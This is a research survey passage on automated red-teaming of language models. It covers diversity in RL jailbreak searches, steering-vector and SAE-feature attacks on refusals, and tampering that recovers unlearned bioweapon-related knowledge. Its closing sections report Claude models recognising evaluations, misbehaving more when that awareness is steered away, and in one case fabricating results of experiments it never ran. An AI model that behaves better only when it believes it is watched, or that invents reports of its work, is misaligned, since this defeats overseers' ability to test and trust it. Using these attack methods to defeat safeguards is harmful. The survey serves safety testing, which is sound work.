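The missing experiment looks feasible. *Control Reinforcement Learning* already has the policy, the critic and the interface to the features. An attacking version would need a reward for harmful answers instead of refusals, and a judge that rejects gibberish. But its results would be easy to overrate. At the 4.6% success rate that Korznikov and colleagues measured, trying 50 random features on each request would produce at least one harmful answer about 90% of the time, if every request were equally easy and the attempts were independent. A trained searcher that got harmful answers to 90% of requests within 50 attempts would therefore have shown no sign of learning. To show that it had learned something, it would have to succeed in fewer attempts than random choice, or find features that keep working on requests it has never seen.

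## Why do automated searches repeat themselves, and what keeps them varied?

A program that learns from rewards tends to find one intervention that works and keep choosing it, which researchers call mode collapse. This does little harm in chess, where a program needs only one good move in each position. But a red-teaming search that succeeds every time may still be nearly useless if it always exploits the same weakness. Red-teamers need to find as many different failures as possible, because developers can repair only the ones that somebody has found.

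### Why maximising reward favours a single answer

Suppose a searcher has only three interventions to choose from, with average rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. If it chooses them with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, its expected reward is

J = 1.0·p₁ + 0.9·p₂ + 0.1·p₃

Moving probability to the first intervention always raises J, so J is highest when p₁ = 1. The policy that maximizes J therefore never uses the second intervention, which is almost as good and might break the safeguard in a completely different way.

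A common remedy is an entropy bonus. Entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, where pᵢ is the probability of choosing intervention i. The searcher maximises J + βH, where J is the expected reward and β sets the size of the bonus. The best policy then chooses each intervention with probability proportional to exp(rᵢ/β), where rᵢ is the intervention's reward. Another remedy is to choose each intervention with probability proportional to its reward, instead of maximising expected reward.

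| Rule | Reward 1.0 | Reward 0.9 | Reward 0.1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected reward | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Entropy bonus, β = 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 0% (0.009%) | 0.97 |
| Entropy bonus, β = 1 | 43% | 39% | 18% | 0.80 |
| Sample in proportion to reward | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.91 |

With a small bonus, most attempts still go to the first intervention, while a large one wastes 18% of them on an intervention that hardly works. Proportional sampling seems a good compromise here only because the example has so few bad options. In an SAE dictionary of 16,384 features where one earns 1.0, one earns 0.9 and the rest earn 0.1, proportional sampling would pick one of the two good features about once in 860 attempts, whereas an entropy bonus with β = 0.1 would do so 40% of the time.

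Attackers that are themselves language models usually train under a KL penalty, which discourages them from drifting far from the original model π₀. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a short proof that this penalty is an entropy bonus plus a preference for whatever π₀ already favours:

−KL(π‖π₀) = H(π) + Σ π(a) ln π₀(a)

The best policy is then proportional to π₀(a)·exp(r(a)/β), so every option that π₀ allows keeps some probability. The paper concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same formula and reaches the opposite conclusion.

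For red-teaming, GX-Chen and colleagues have the stronger argument, because a probability can be above zero and still be too small to matter. At β = 0.001, which they give as an example of a weak penalty, the intervention with a reward of 0.9 would be e¹⁰⁰ times less likely than the one with a reward of 1.0, if π₀ favoured them equally. They also point out that when two answers earn the same reward, training leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged from π₀. If the original model was 1,000 times less likely to write one successful attack than another with the same reward, the best policy is too, whatever the value of β. This is a serious drawback for red-teaming, because other testers are least likely to have tried the unusual attacks. To correct it, GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good but unlikely answers until the best policy gives them the same probability as a good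 answer that π₀ favours.

### How collapse sets in during training

These formulas describe where training ends up. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, looked at how it gets there. They showed that for a simple policy trained only on expected reward, the probabilities of any two outcomes i and j change as

d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

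where a is the outcome's reward minus the current average. Suppose two attacks always succeed (reward 1) and currently have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, while everything else fails. The average reward is 0.6, so both attacks have an a of 0.4. The right-hand side is 0.16 − 0.08, which is positive, so the more common attack pulls further ahead even though the two are equally good. It simply gets more practice. The pull weakens as failures become rare, but it never reverses.

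An entropy bonus did not prevent collapse in an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, which used a grid with four equally good regions. They trained with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same task, and nearly all of the probability went to one region. Their claim that collapse is inevitable whatever entropy bonus one adds goes too far, because the bonus changes the objective, and the best policy under the new objective gives every option some probability.

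They correct this by dividing each reward by the outcome's estimated probability. Say a searcher makes 16 attempts and four succeed, three by the same method and one by a different method. The three repeated successes have a frequency of 3/16, so each earns 16/3, or about 5.3. The fourth earns 16, as much as the other three combined. With this change, the policy found all four regions of the grid, and its distance from the target distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. The method also needs a rule for when two successes count as the same outcome, which is easy to define on a grid but hard to define for attacks.

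Red-teaming with prompts provides direct evidence of this narrowing. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker against a smaller defender that was learning at the same time, and rewarded the attacker only for success. Tava measured variety by converting each attack into an embedding (a vector meant to capture a text's meaning), averaging the distance between attacks on the same request, and dividing that average by the untrained attacker's. After 24 updates, this ratio was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in three runs. Over the same period, the success rate in training rose from about 4% to about 40%, so tracking success alone would not have revealed the loss of variety.

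In two of the runs, variety rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting level before declining. Nearly all attacks failed during the rise, so a high variety score means little by itself.

In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava tried to find out where the narrowing starts. After 12 updates, the attacker had kept 89% of its variety against a defender that learned to block attacks, but only 50% against one that never changed, which suggests that the defender's learning does not cause the narrowing. Attacks that closely resembled an earlier success were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than those that resembled an earlier failure, so rewarding only success keeps leading the attacker back to similar attacks. The size of each update seemed to matter little. Tava ran each condition only once and did not vary the reward, so the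 study supports the theory but does not prove it.

### Paying for novelty

The most direct remedy is to reward an attack for being different from earlier ones. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) adds two novelty rewards and an entropy bonus to the usual objective. One reward falls as an attack shares more words and phrases with earlier attacks, and the other falls as its embedding gets closer to theirs. Both compare an attack with everything the attacker has written during training, so a successful attack receives a smaller reward each time the attacker repeats it.

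An entropy bonus does not take past attacks into account, so a policy that picks at random from ten old attacks can have fairly high entropy without producing anything new. In Hong and colleagues' tests, the bonus alone slightly increased the spread of embeddings but did not make the wording more varied. Sampling more randomly increased variety somewhat, but much less than the novelty rewards did. A stronger KL penalty also increased variety, but it made the attacks less effective. The full method produced clearly more varied attacks than ordinary reinforcement learning. It was about as effective on a text-continuation task and more effective against two instruction-following models, presumably because the attacker explored more.

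They also used a very small attacker, with 137 million parameters, against Llama-2-7B-chat and found 196 prompts whose answers a classifier rated as toxic. The printed examples are unconvincing and look like classifier errors. In one, the model politely explains that college football is not a real activity, and the classifier gives a 51% probability of toxicity. In another, the model says that a language model cannot become a doctor, and the classifier gives 94%. Rewarding a searcher more for new successes encourages it to collect such errors, because each is a new way of getting the reward. An internal search would face the same problem, probably more severely, because steering can produce odd text unlike anything the judge was trained on.

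Novelty rewards also need careful weighting. Hong and colleagues say the right weight may depend on the model and the task. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes a similar reward for attacks that differ from a reference set. In one comparison, this reward slightly lowered success on familiar tasks and raised it on unfamiliar ones. With some settings, however, training collapsed for reasons the researchers could not explain.

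Jailbreak-R1 (Guo et al.) avoids part of the weighting problem by ranking all the attacks written for one request by how distinctive they are. The most distinctive attack receives a bonus of 1 and the most typical receives 0. In the final stage of training, a successful attack receives a total reward between 1 and 2, while a failed attack receives 0, however original it is. On eight models, the attacker succeeded on about 65% of HarmBench requests, compared with 52% for the best earlier method in the comparison. Its diversity scores were between 0.96 and 0.99.

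Much of that variety came from the examples the attacker started with. A version that skipped the first stage, in which the attacker imitates known jailbreaks, succeeded on 56% of requests and had diversity scores of 0.84 to 0.88. Across training, success went up and diversity went down, as Tava found. The diversity score probably overstates the method's diversity, because it uses the same kinds of text similarity that the attacker was rewarded for reducing.

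Defining what counts as a different attack is itself a problem. *CoFiBreak* (2026) argues that embedding distance mixes up the attacker's method with the content of the request. Two prompts that use the same trick may be far apart simply because one asks about fraud and the other about burglary. CoFiBreak therefore has a language model sort attacks into a fixed list of strategies and rewards the attacker for covering more of them. It found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful strategies as the strongest alternative. Its drawback is that it cannot add new strategies to the list during training.

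### Sampling successes in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) are policies that learn to choose each option in proportion to its reward. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, used this method because they found that earlier attackers, even with novelty rewards, either repeated themselves or produced varied attacks that did not work. Training minimises

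L(x) = ( ln( Z·p(x) / R(x) ) )²

where p(x) is the probability that the attacker writes prompt x, R(x) is its reward and Z is a number learned along the way. If the loss is zero for every prompt, then p(x) = R(x)/Z, which is proportional sampling. In the example with three interventions, Z should be 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 2. A policy that chose the first one 90% of the time would have a loss of (ln 1.8)², about 0.35, and training would push that probability down even though the intervention always succeeds.

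Their reward is

R(x) = exp( average of ln P(toxic) / β ) · π₀(x)^(1/γ)

The first factor is high when a classifier rates the target's answers as toxic, and the second is high when the prompt reads like natural text. Because the reward contains an exponential, sampling in proportion to it gives the same kind of distribution as training with an entropy bonus. Lee and colleagues note that the two approaches are equivalent for text. A GFlowNet is therefore another way to train towards the distribution that β defines, and researchers still have to choose β.

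That choice was difficult. Three of their prompts had nearly identical toxicity scores, but the logarithms of their probabilities under the original model were −26, −83 and −88. With γ = 1, a proportional sampler would write the first about e⁵⁷ times as often as the second. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They saved every first-stage prompt that passed thresholds for toxicity and naturalness, then trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate the saved prompts, counting each equally. This took less than 5% of the total training time. They report that the resulting attacks were more varied and more effective than those from the methods they compared against, and that many also worked on models the attacker had not trained against.

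A search over features could easily copy the second stage. The program could log every intervention that passed a test for harmful answers and stayed within a limit on disturbance, then weight them all equally. This would remove the need to find the right β, but the log would contain only interventions that the first stage had tried.

### Keeping an archive

Quality-diversity search protects variety by limiting which solutions compete with each other. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) applied it to prompts, building on an algorithm called MAP-Elites. It keeps a grid of attacks, for example with risk category along one side and attack style along the other, and each cell holds the single best attack of its kind. The system repeats a simple loop:

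1. Take an attack from the grid and choose a cell to aim for.
2. Have a language model rewrite the attack to fit that cell.
3. Run the new attack on the target.
4. Have another model judge whether it beats the attack already in the cell, and keep the winner.

An attack cannot replace one in another cell, however much higher its reward, so the collection stays varied. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis that covers the same method, explains that it makes sense to start from attacks in other cells because an attack that works for one kind of crime often needs only small changes to work for another. Besides its safety tests, *Rainbow Teaming* reports hundreds of effective attacks in question answering and hundreds more in cybersecurity.

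The grid guarantees variety only in the differences that the researchers built into it. If two weaknesses fall in the same cell, the system keeps only one. *RainbowPlus* (2025) describes MAP-Elites as using a function to assign each solution to a cell. For prompts, a language model can do this by reading the text, but an intervention has no text to read. A grid of layers and feature clusters would be simple to build, but it would guarantee variety in where the search intervenes, not in the kinds of failure it finds.

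### Changing the target

When Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red-teamer, against a single defender in early experiments, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training only the attacker also made this collapse more likely, and the resulting attackers did worse against defenders not used in training. This agrees with Tava's result for the fixed defender.

To keep the attacker's methods varied, researchers trained it against many defenders, including some that were highly robust to particular kinds of attack. If no single attack beats every defender, the attacker gets more reward by looking for each one's weak point. In one test, they trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then replayed the attacks that had worked on each defender against the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, so the attacker had learned more than one kind of attack.

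This is a better test of variety than comparing texts, because it depends on what the attacks do. However, an attacker that used exactly one trick per defender, a different one each time, would pass the test while revealing only one weakness in each defender. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red's attacks are very diverse even within one training environment, but they base this on reading the attacks and give no measurement.

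An internal searcher cannot easily use this method, because a vector found in one model generally has no meaning in another with a different residual stream. The searcher could instead train against several versions of the same model, for instance ones with different fine-tuning.

### Variety in the choice of features

Cho and colleagues, whose policy picks one SAE feature for each token, use a rule called Adaptive Feature Masking to keep that policy from settling on a few features. At the start of each answer, the policy may choose only from a small set, such as the features that are active most often. After each token, the program adds every feature that was active on it:

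allowed at t + 1 = allowed at t, plus all features active at t

The rule had small effects. When the program chose features at random, adding the mask raised refusals of harmful requests on HarmBench from 45.35% to 46.96%, and unbiased answers on the bias benchmark from 58.36% to 60.16%. The HarmBench gain is about as large as the usual variation between training runs of the full method.

Cho and colleagues also report the entropy of the policy's choices, which was 2.9 on HarmBench and 6.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. If they used natural logarithms, the choices were as varied as if the policy had picked evenly from about 19 features on HarmBench and about 800 on GSM8K. Part of the gap may be due to length, since the HarmBench answers had 32 tokens and the mathematics answers up to 1,024. The figures don't show how much variety the mask adds, because they don't compare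 runs with and without it. They also come from a policy that was learning to cause refusals, and an attacker might need many more features or fewer.

The mask admits only features that already fire, which is a serious drawback for red-teaming. With about 100 active features per token, a 32-token answer can add at most 3,200 of the 16,384 features to the initial set, and in practice far fewer, because many features stay active from one token to the next. A harmful request would be unlikely to activate Korznikov and colleagues' "brand identity" feature, so a masked search could easily miss it. The mask also does not discourage repetition, because a feature that enters the allowed set stays there, and the policy can choose it for every remaining token. The mask may still be worthwhile if the aim is to keep the altered activations close to ordinary ones rather than to vary the search.

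### Eight hundred vectors, one behaviour

Searches for steering vectors usually enforce variety geometrically. Mack and Turner, for example, required the vectors in a batch to be perpendicular to one another. But a forum post from a 2024 research programme, *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, shows that perpendicular vectors can still produce the same behaviour.

The experiment began with a vector found by Mack and Turner's method, which made a small chat model, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, answer questions with computer code. The researcher then trained a new vector to produce the same average activations at layer 16 while staying perpendicular to the original. Each later vector had to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The model's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so there can be at most 2,048 such vectors. The search produced 1,558 before the vectors began shrinking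 to zero, and most of those up to the 800s still made the model write code.

The researcher checked this impression by comparing the model's next-token probabilities under each new vector with those under the original. The KL divergence between them stayed close to zero until around vector 700. A vector that weakened refusals also had many perpendicular counterparts with nearly the same effect, while vectors for two less common behaviours had few.

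The copies were much longer than the original vector, which had a length of 7. When the researcher shortened some of them to that length, the model refused as usual. It also refused when the researcher used the average of the first 20 copies, which the post treats as evidence that the vectors do not combine. A simpler explanation may be that the average was too short, since the average of 20 perpendicular vectors of equal length is only 22% as long as each of them.

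The post offers two explanations without fully endorsing either. The model might represent a common behaviour such as coding in many redundant ways, or the vectors might be artificial inputs unlike anything the model normally computes. Another possibility is that later layers respond weakly and in the same way to many directions, so a long enough vector along any of them has the same effect. That would fit the need for longer vectors.

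The search was designed to find copies, so it cannot show how often an ordinary search would return them. But duplicates also turn up when nobody is looking for them. In Mack and Turner's backdoor experiment, three of 100 perpendicular vectors produced the same hateful message. A red-team report that counted vectors instead of behaviours would have listed three failures for that one message, and more than 800 for the single behaviour in the coding experiment.

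### Measuring variety in what the model does

Different vectors can have the same effect, so a measure of variety has to compare the model's behaviour rather than the vectors. It also has to count only successful interventions, because otherwise a search could score highly by producing many kinds of nonsense.

One option is to compare the altered models' output probabilities, as the forum post did, though it used only one prompt and the first token of the answer. Two interventions can start an answer the same way and then produce very different text, so a fuller test would feed the same answers to both altered models and average the divergence between their probabilities over many tokens and prompts.

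A tester can also record which requests each intervention unlocks. Suppose interventions A and B unlock the same 30 requests out of 100, while C unlocks ten others. A search that ranks interventions by success rate would keep A and B, which together unlock 30 requests, although A and C would unlock 40. A large overlap can also suggest that two interventions share a mechanism. If each unlocks 30 of 100 requests, they would have nine in common by chance, on average. An overlap of 28 would therefore suggest a shared mechanism, but it could also occur because those requests are the easiest to unlock. Comparing the result with the overlap between random vectors would help rule out that explanation.

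Sorting the answers by type gives a more readable result. A judge could label each success as role-play, a disclaimer followed by compliance, and so on. The tester could then convert the share of each type into an effective number of types, exp(H), where H is the entropy of the shares. If 90 of 100 successes were role-play and 10 were disclaimers followed by compliance, this number would be 1.4 rather than 2. Like CoFiBreak's list of strategies, a fixed list of labels would have no place for a failure that nobody expected.

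These measures could also serve as rewards. Hong and colleagues tested an earlier method that rewards the attacker for drawing varied responses from the target, and found that it did little to vary the prompts. That was a fault in a search over prompts, but rewarding varied responses may be closer to what a tester wants in a search over activations, because hundreds of different vectors are of little use if the model responds to all of them in the same way. Similarly, dividing rewards by frequency, as Sinha and colleagues do, would help only if the program counted behaviours rather than vectors, since each of the 800 vectors would count as new.

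The most informative test, which also takes the most work, is to retrain the model against one group of interventions, as a developer might do with a refusal direction, and then run the others on the retrained model. If new searches no longer find the original failure, any of the other interventions that still succeed exploit something the retraining did not fix.

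## Does searching inside the model find failures that prompts miss?

An internal search of a hosted model is worthwhile only if it gives the developer information that prompt testing would not. It might find a failure that some prompt could also cause, before anyone has found that prompt. It might predict how well the model will resist future prompt attacks. Or it might reveal behaviour that the model hides when it detects a test. The evidence for these three claims is uneven, and much of it comes from methods other than a search over activations.

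### Eleven attacks on suppressed knowledge

Most of the evidence on prompt attacks comes from Che and colleagues. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to lose its knowledge of hazardous biology, a process called unlearning. They used eight methods and saved eight versions of the model at different points in each training run. Adding one model released by other researchers brought the total to 65. They measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which the original model scored 70% and guessing would score about 25%.

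A model that can no longer write a sentence will also fail a biology test, so they gave each model an unlearning score that subtracts the general damage:

U = ( (W₀ − W) − (G₀ − G) ) / (W₀ − 0.25)

W is accuracy on WMDP-Bio, G is the average of three tests of general ability, and W₀ and G₀ are the original model's results. A score of 1 means that the model does no better than guessing on hazardous biology and has lost no general ability. The best method, Representation Rerouting, cut accuracy from 70% to 26% and G by only 0.01, for a score of (0.44 − 0.01)/0.45, or 0.96. Tamper Attack Resistance cut accuracy almost as far but scored only 0.09, because the model could barely write.

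Che and colleagues then tried to recover the knowledge. Five of their attacks changed only the prompt. Two of these used gradients, one searched for text to which the model assigns high probability, one used a language model to rewrite the prompt repeatedly, and one was a prompt written by a person.

The other six were model tampering attacks, and only two of them worked on activations. One perturbed the vectors that represent the input tokens, and the other perturbed activations further inside the model. The remaining four changed the weights. Pruning deleted the weights that seemed to matter least, and benign fine-tuning retrained the model on ordinary encyclopedia text. The last two retrained it on biology papers, one by adjusting all the weights and the other by training a small set of added weights (LoRA).

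The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy for the original model and for the best version from five of the eight methods.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
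| Representation Noising | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Across all eight methods, the best prompt attack recovered 1 to 14 percentage points. The best tampering attack recovered 31 to 47 points, except against Tamper Attack Resistance, where it recovered 8.

Retraining was the strongest form of tampering. With at most 16 steps and 128 examples, it recovered more than 30 points against every method that had left the model usable. Against six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples recovered more than 25 points. Most of the knowledge must therefore still have been in the weights. These attacks trained on biology papers, which could have taught the model the subject again, but one step is very unlikely to teach a model that much biology.

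### Could a prompt have caused the same failure?

Prompt attacks recovered 2 points from Representation Rerouting, while tampering recovered 40. Some of the 38-point difference may reflect failures that no prompt could cause, rather than failures that prompt testing missed, because someone who can only send text can't retrain the model.

The experiment may also understate what prompts can do. Che and colleagues required every attack to work on all questions at once, because an attack tailored to one question could push the model towards the letter of the right answer without recovering any knowledge. That precaution is sensible, but a real attacker could put all their effort into a prompt for a single question.

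So the comparison cannot show that any particular failure found by tampering has a matching prompt. To show that, a tester has to look for text that exploits the internal weakness. Wollschläger and colleagues did this when they found strings that suppressed one of their refusal directions and bypassed some refusals. In the other good example, Mack and Turner used trained vectors to bring out planted backdoors. Each backdoor had a trigger, so a matching prompt certainly existed, but a tester who did not know the trigger could have run many ordinary prompts without hitting it.

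These two results show that the claim is sometimes true, but they give little idea of how often. A developer would want to know what share of the interventions that defeat a safeguard have a counterpart in text. Estimating that share would require looking for counterparts to a large and varied sample of interventions.

### Predicting prompt attacks that nobody has invented

An internal attack can be informative even if no prompt reproduces it exactly, as long as its success predicts how well prompt attacks will work. Che and colleagues tested this, using their prompt attacks as stand-ins for future attacks.

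Across the 65 models, the accuracy recovered by both kinds of activation attack correlated positively with the accuracy recovered by the best of the five prompt attacks. The same was true of pruning and benign fine-tuning. The better of the two attacks that retrained on biology papers recovered at least as much accuracy as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, so a tester could treat its result as a cautious upper estimate of what prompts would achieve.

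Che and colleagues also tested these relationships on a prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Most of the team had never seen the attack, since only the members who worked at the institute had access to it. The correlations were weaker this time. They mention only pruning and benign fine-tuning as still clearly correlated with the institute's attack, which suggests that the activation attacks were worse predictors in the test that most resembled the real problem. Retraining matched or beat the institute's attack on 60 of the 65 models.

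Adding tampering results to prompt results also improved predictions of the worst prompt result. A model that used four prompt attacks reached a correlation of 0.77, and one that could use both kinds of attack reached 0.83, which raised the variance explained from 59% to 69%. Some of this improvement could be luck if Che and colleagues compared the best set of four attacks in each case, because there are 330 ways to choose four from all eleven attacks and only five ways to choose four from the five prompt attacks.

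Two other problems somewhat weaken the evidence from these correlations. The 65 models are not independent, since 64 of them come from eight training runs on the same original model. Che and colleagues acknowledge this and don't use their p-values as formal tests. Also, a model can recover only what it has lost, so a version saved early in training, which still scores 60%, has little room to improve under any attack, while a version at 26% has a lot. This alone would make the results of different attacks correlate. Che and colleagues gave more weight to models with high unlearning scores, which reduces the effect but may not remove it.

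### Do different attacks exploit the same weakness?

Che and colleagues also asked how many separate kinds of vulnerability their attacks had measured. They took the models' results on eleven attacks and applied principal component analysis, which finds a few combined scores that capture as much of the variation in a larger set of numbers as possible. Three scores explained 89% of the variation between models. If the results of the eleven attacks had varied equally and been unrelated, three scores would have explained little more than three elevenths, or 27%. Che and colleagues conclude that the attacks exploit related mechanisms.

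The 89% may mostly reflect the retraining attacks, and the three scores could explain much less of the variation in prompt attacks. The method gives most weight to whatever varies most, and the retraining attacks produced much larger changes than the prompt attacks did. The paper describes centring the results for each attack but not rescaling them to a common spread. The first of the three scores mainly separated the two biology-retraining attacks from everything else.

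Their clustering of the attacks avoids this problem because it uses correlations. As expected, attacks that work in similar ways tended to group together. Less obviously, pruning and benign fine-tuning behaved most like the prompt attacks that do not use gradients. Neither form of tampering tries to recover the knowledge, so perhaps they and the gradient-free prompts succeed when the suppression is so fragile that almost any small disturbance breaks it.

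### Does this carry over to refusals?

Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to test whether these results also hold for refusal training. Eight had been tuned to refuse harmful requests, including some trained against internal attacks, and the ninth had been tuned to comply with harmful requests.

All of the safety-tuned versions were vulnerable to tampering, and retraining again tended to succeed more often than prompts. But with only nine models, Che and colleagues found no clear evidence of a reliable correlation between tampering and prompt attacks. Tampering results did correlate well with results from Cascade, Haize Labs' proprietary attack that works over several turns of conversation. Three combined scores explained 96% of the variation in the results, but nine models allow at most eight independent scores of this kind, so a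 few of them will always explain a large share.

The evidence that tampering predicts prompt attacks is weak for refusals, which are the subject of most internal searches. It comes from nine relatives of one small model from 2024, and two of the comparisons gave different answers.

The case for activation attacks in particular is even weaker. The useful upper estimate comes from retraining, which a developer can do to its own model in a few steps. Che and colleagues found no comparable bound from perturbing activations. They also optimised their perturbations by gradient descent, so their results are not direct evidence about searches over SAE features or random vectors.

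Activation attacks still have some practical advantages. An outside auditor may have an interface for changing activations but no permission to retrain the model. An activation attack also leaves the weights unchanged, so nobody can object that it taught the model something new. All the tampering attacks, including those on activations, needed fewer runs of the model than the best prompt attacks, so a developer could use tampering attacks to compare many candidate versions of a model, then run prompt attacks on the few that do best.

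### Behaviour that a model hides during tests

Testing with more prompts does not help if the model recognises all of them as tests. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". It is the best argument for searching inside the model, because an auditor may be able to suppress the recognition and see what the model does without it.

This idea is hard to check because nobody knows how an ordinary model would have behaved if it had not noticed the test. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, avoided this problem by building a model whose hidden behaviour they knew. They first trained it on two sets of documents about itself. One set described it as adding type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of Python code expects) during evaluations but not in real use. The other described it as able to recognise a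 particular cue that always meant a test. They then had the model write code in test settings and trained it further on the attempts that contained type hints.

The finished model wrote type hints more often when the context looked like a test. Adding a steering vector suppressed this difference, so the model behaved during a test as it would in real use. The researchers computed the vector, which represents "this is a test", from the original model before any of the extra training, so they didn't need examples of the hidden behaviour that the model learned later. A real auditor would not have such examples.

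The type-hint experiment is a clean demonstration, but an easy case. The model had no strong reason to keep the behaviour, and the researchers had taught it a single explicit cue. A model that had learned its own cues for recognising tests during training might represent them in many different ways, and one vector might not cover them all.

### Suppressing test awareness in Claude

Anthropic has used the same approach on its own models before release. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes the company's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the later stages of training, the model had become more aware of tests, and SAE features related to evaluations had become more active. The researchers steered the model against those features and against vectors computed from contrasting pairs, such as a statement that a scenario was fictional and one that it was real. The model then mentioned less often that it might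 be in a test.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives a fuller account of a similar experiment. (A system card is the report that a developer publishes on a model's abilities and safety tests.) The researchers computed three vectors, each from pairs of prompts that differed in one respect:

- whether an agent recognises that it is in a test;
- whether the prompt indicates that somebody is monitoring the outputs;
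- whether an agent behaves differently when observed and unobserved.

The control vectors used for comparison came from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving at a station and another about it leaving.

They subtracted each vector at every layer, at a strength of about a tenth of the average length of a middle-layer activation. At higher strengths, a noticeable number of outputs were odd or broken. Korznikov and colleagues steered more strongly but at only one layer, whereas small changes at every layer can add up. The researchers then ran the steered model through Anthropic's automated audit, in which one language model plays out scenarios with the target and a judge scores the target's conduct on a scale up to 10.

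Steering made the model mention testing less and misbehave somewhat more. The largest increase was in cooperation with users who wanted to misuse it, with smaller increases in obedience to harmful system prompts and in deceiving users without being asked to. The increase in deception came from slightly higher scores on ordinary transcripts, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 even with steering. The effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Anthropic calls the overall increase modest in one passage and moderate in another, and gives its size only in charts. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

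The control vectors had small or statistically insignificant effects. Random steering can weaken refusals by itself, so this result matters: most of the increase seems to depend on what the vectors represent. The card is less clear about which vector was responsible. It first attributes the increase to all three, but after describing the largest effects, it reports that "the other evaluation awareness vectors" did little more than the controls. The experiment used an early version of the model, so the released version might have responded differently.

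Anthropic later repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.7 with the same three vectors. The effect on deception and on leaving out important information was slightly larger than in earlier models, though still modest.

### What does the increase in misuse mean?

The most obvious explanation is that Claude is slightly more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests. Anthropic offered another possibility in its system card for Opus 4.6, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Checking whether a situation is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with a real criminal.

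The second reading has some merit. In one scenario from the Mythos Preview audit, a user of a fictional black market asks for help buying weapons-grade uranium. A model could reasonably find this request both suspicious and artificial, and might represent the two similarly. Subtracting the vector for "this is a test" would then also remove some of the suspicion. This overlap would also explain why misuse rose more than deception or self-preservation, which depend less on how the model sees the user.

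As thezvi remarks, it should not be very hard to find out whether the vector does more than keep the model from suspecting a test. One way would be to apply the vector while the model responds to recorded misuse attempts by real users, in which it shows no sign of suspecting a test. If the vector still made the model more cooperative, it would be doing something other than suppressing that suspicion.

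The small effects on other behaviours are also hard to interpret. For Opus 4.6, thezvi reports that steering reduced the model's stated awareness of being tested but could leave its unstated awareness largely intact. If that also happened in Mythos Preview, the model may have behaved well in some steered scenarios because it still detected that they were tests. An auditor who finds no change after suppression therefore needs separate evidence that the suppression worked.

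### Reading activations instead of changing them

Anthropic studied Mythos Preview with a tool it calls an activation verbalizer, which turns the activation at one token into a short English description. The researchers left out scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring, then applied the tool at the point where the model was about to begin each reply. They found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, usually without any mention of it in the reply. Another 9.4% were ambiguous, and 83% showed no signs. Only seven of about 2,700 turns from real coding work inside the company showed any.

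The researchers also built a simpler detector from the difference in mean activations between prompts that mentioned a test and prompts that did not. Its results were noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's. The vectors in the steering experiment were built in much the same way, so it is uncertain whether subtracting them suppresses the awareness that the verbalizer detects.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, describes a more automated version. A Claude-based investigator reads a transcript along with descriptions of the model's activations, written by a separate network called a natural language autoencoder. The investigator looks for places where the model's internal state differs from what it wrote. The card's section on model internals contains no steering experiment.

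In one transcript, the model had written two strategies for a browser game and reported that the second won decisively in its runs, although it had no way of running code. The descriptions of its activations at those words indicated that it was inventing the experiment. In other transcripts, the model internally represented a situation as a fake refusal test and complied with the request anyway. Evaluation awareness evidently does not always make a model behave better, so suppressing it could also make a model look safer.

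These readouts help explain why a model did something, but they are weaker evidence that internal methods find failures that output testing misses. The investigator worked on transcripts that Anthropic's ordinary monitoring had already flagged. A careful reader of the game transcript could have spotted the false claim by noticing that the model had no tools. The descriptions added a reason to think the model was not merely confused, but accepting that reason requires trusting a second network's description of the first.

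### How much does awareness change behaviour in newer models?

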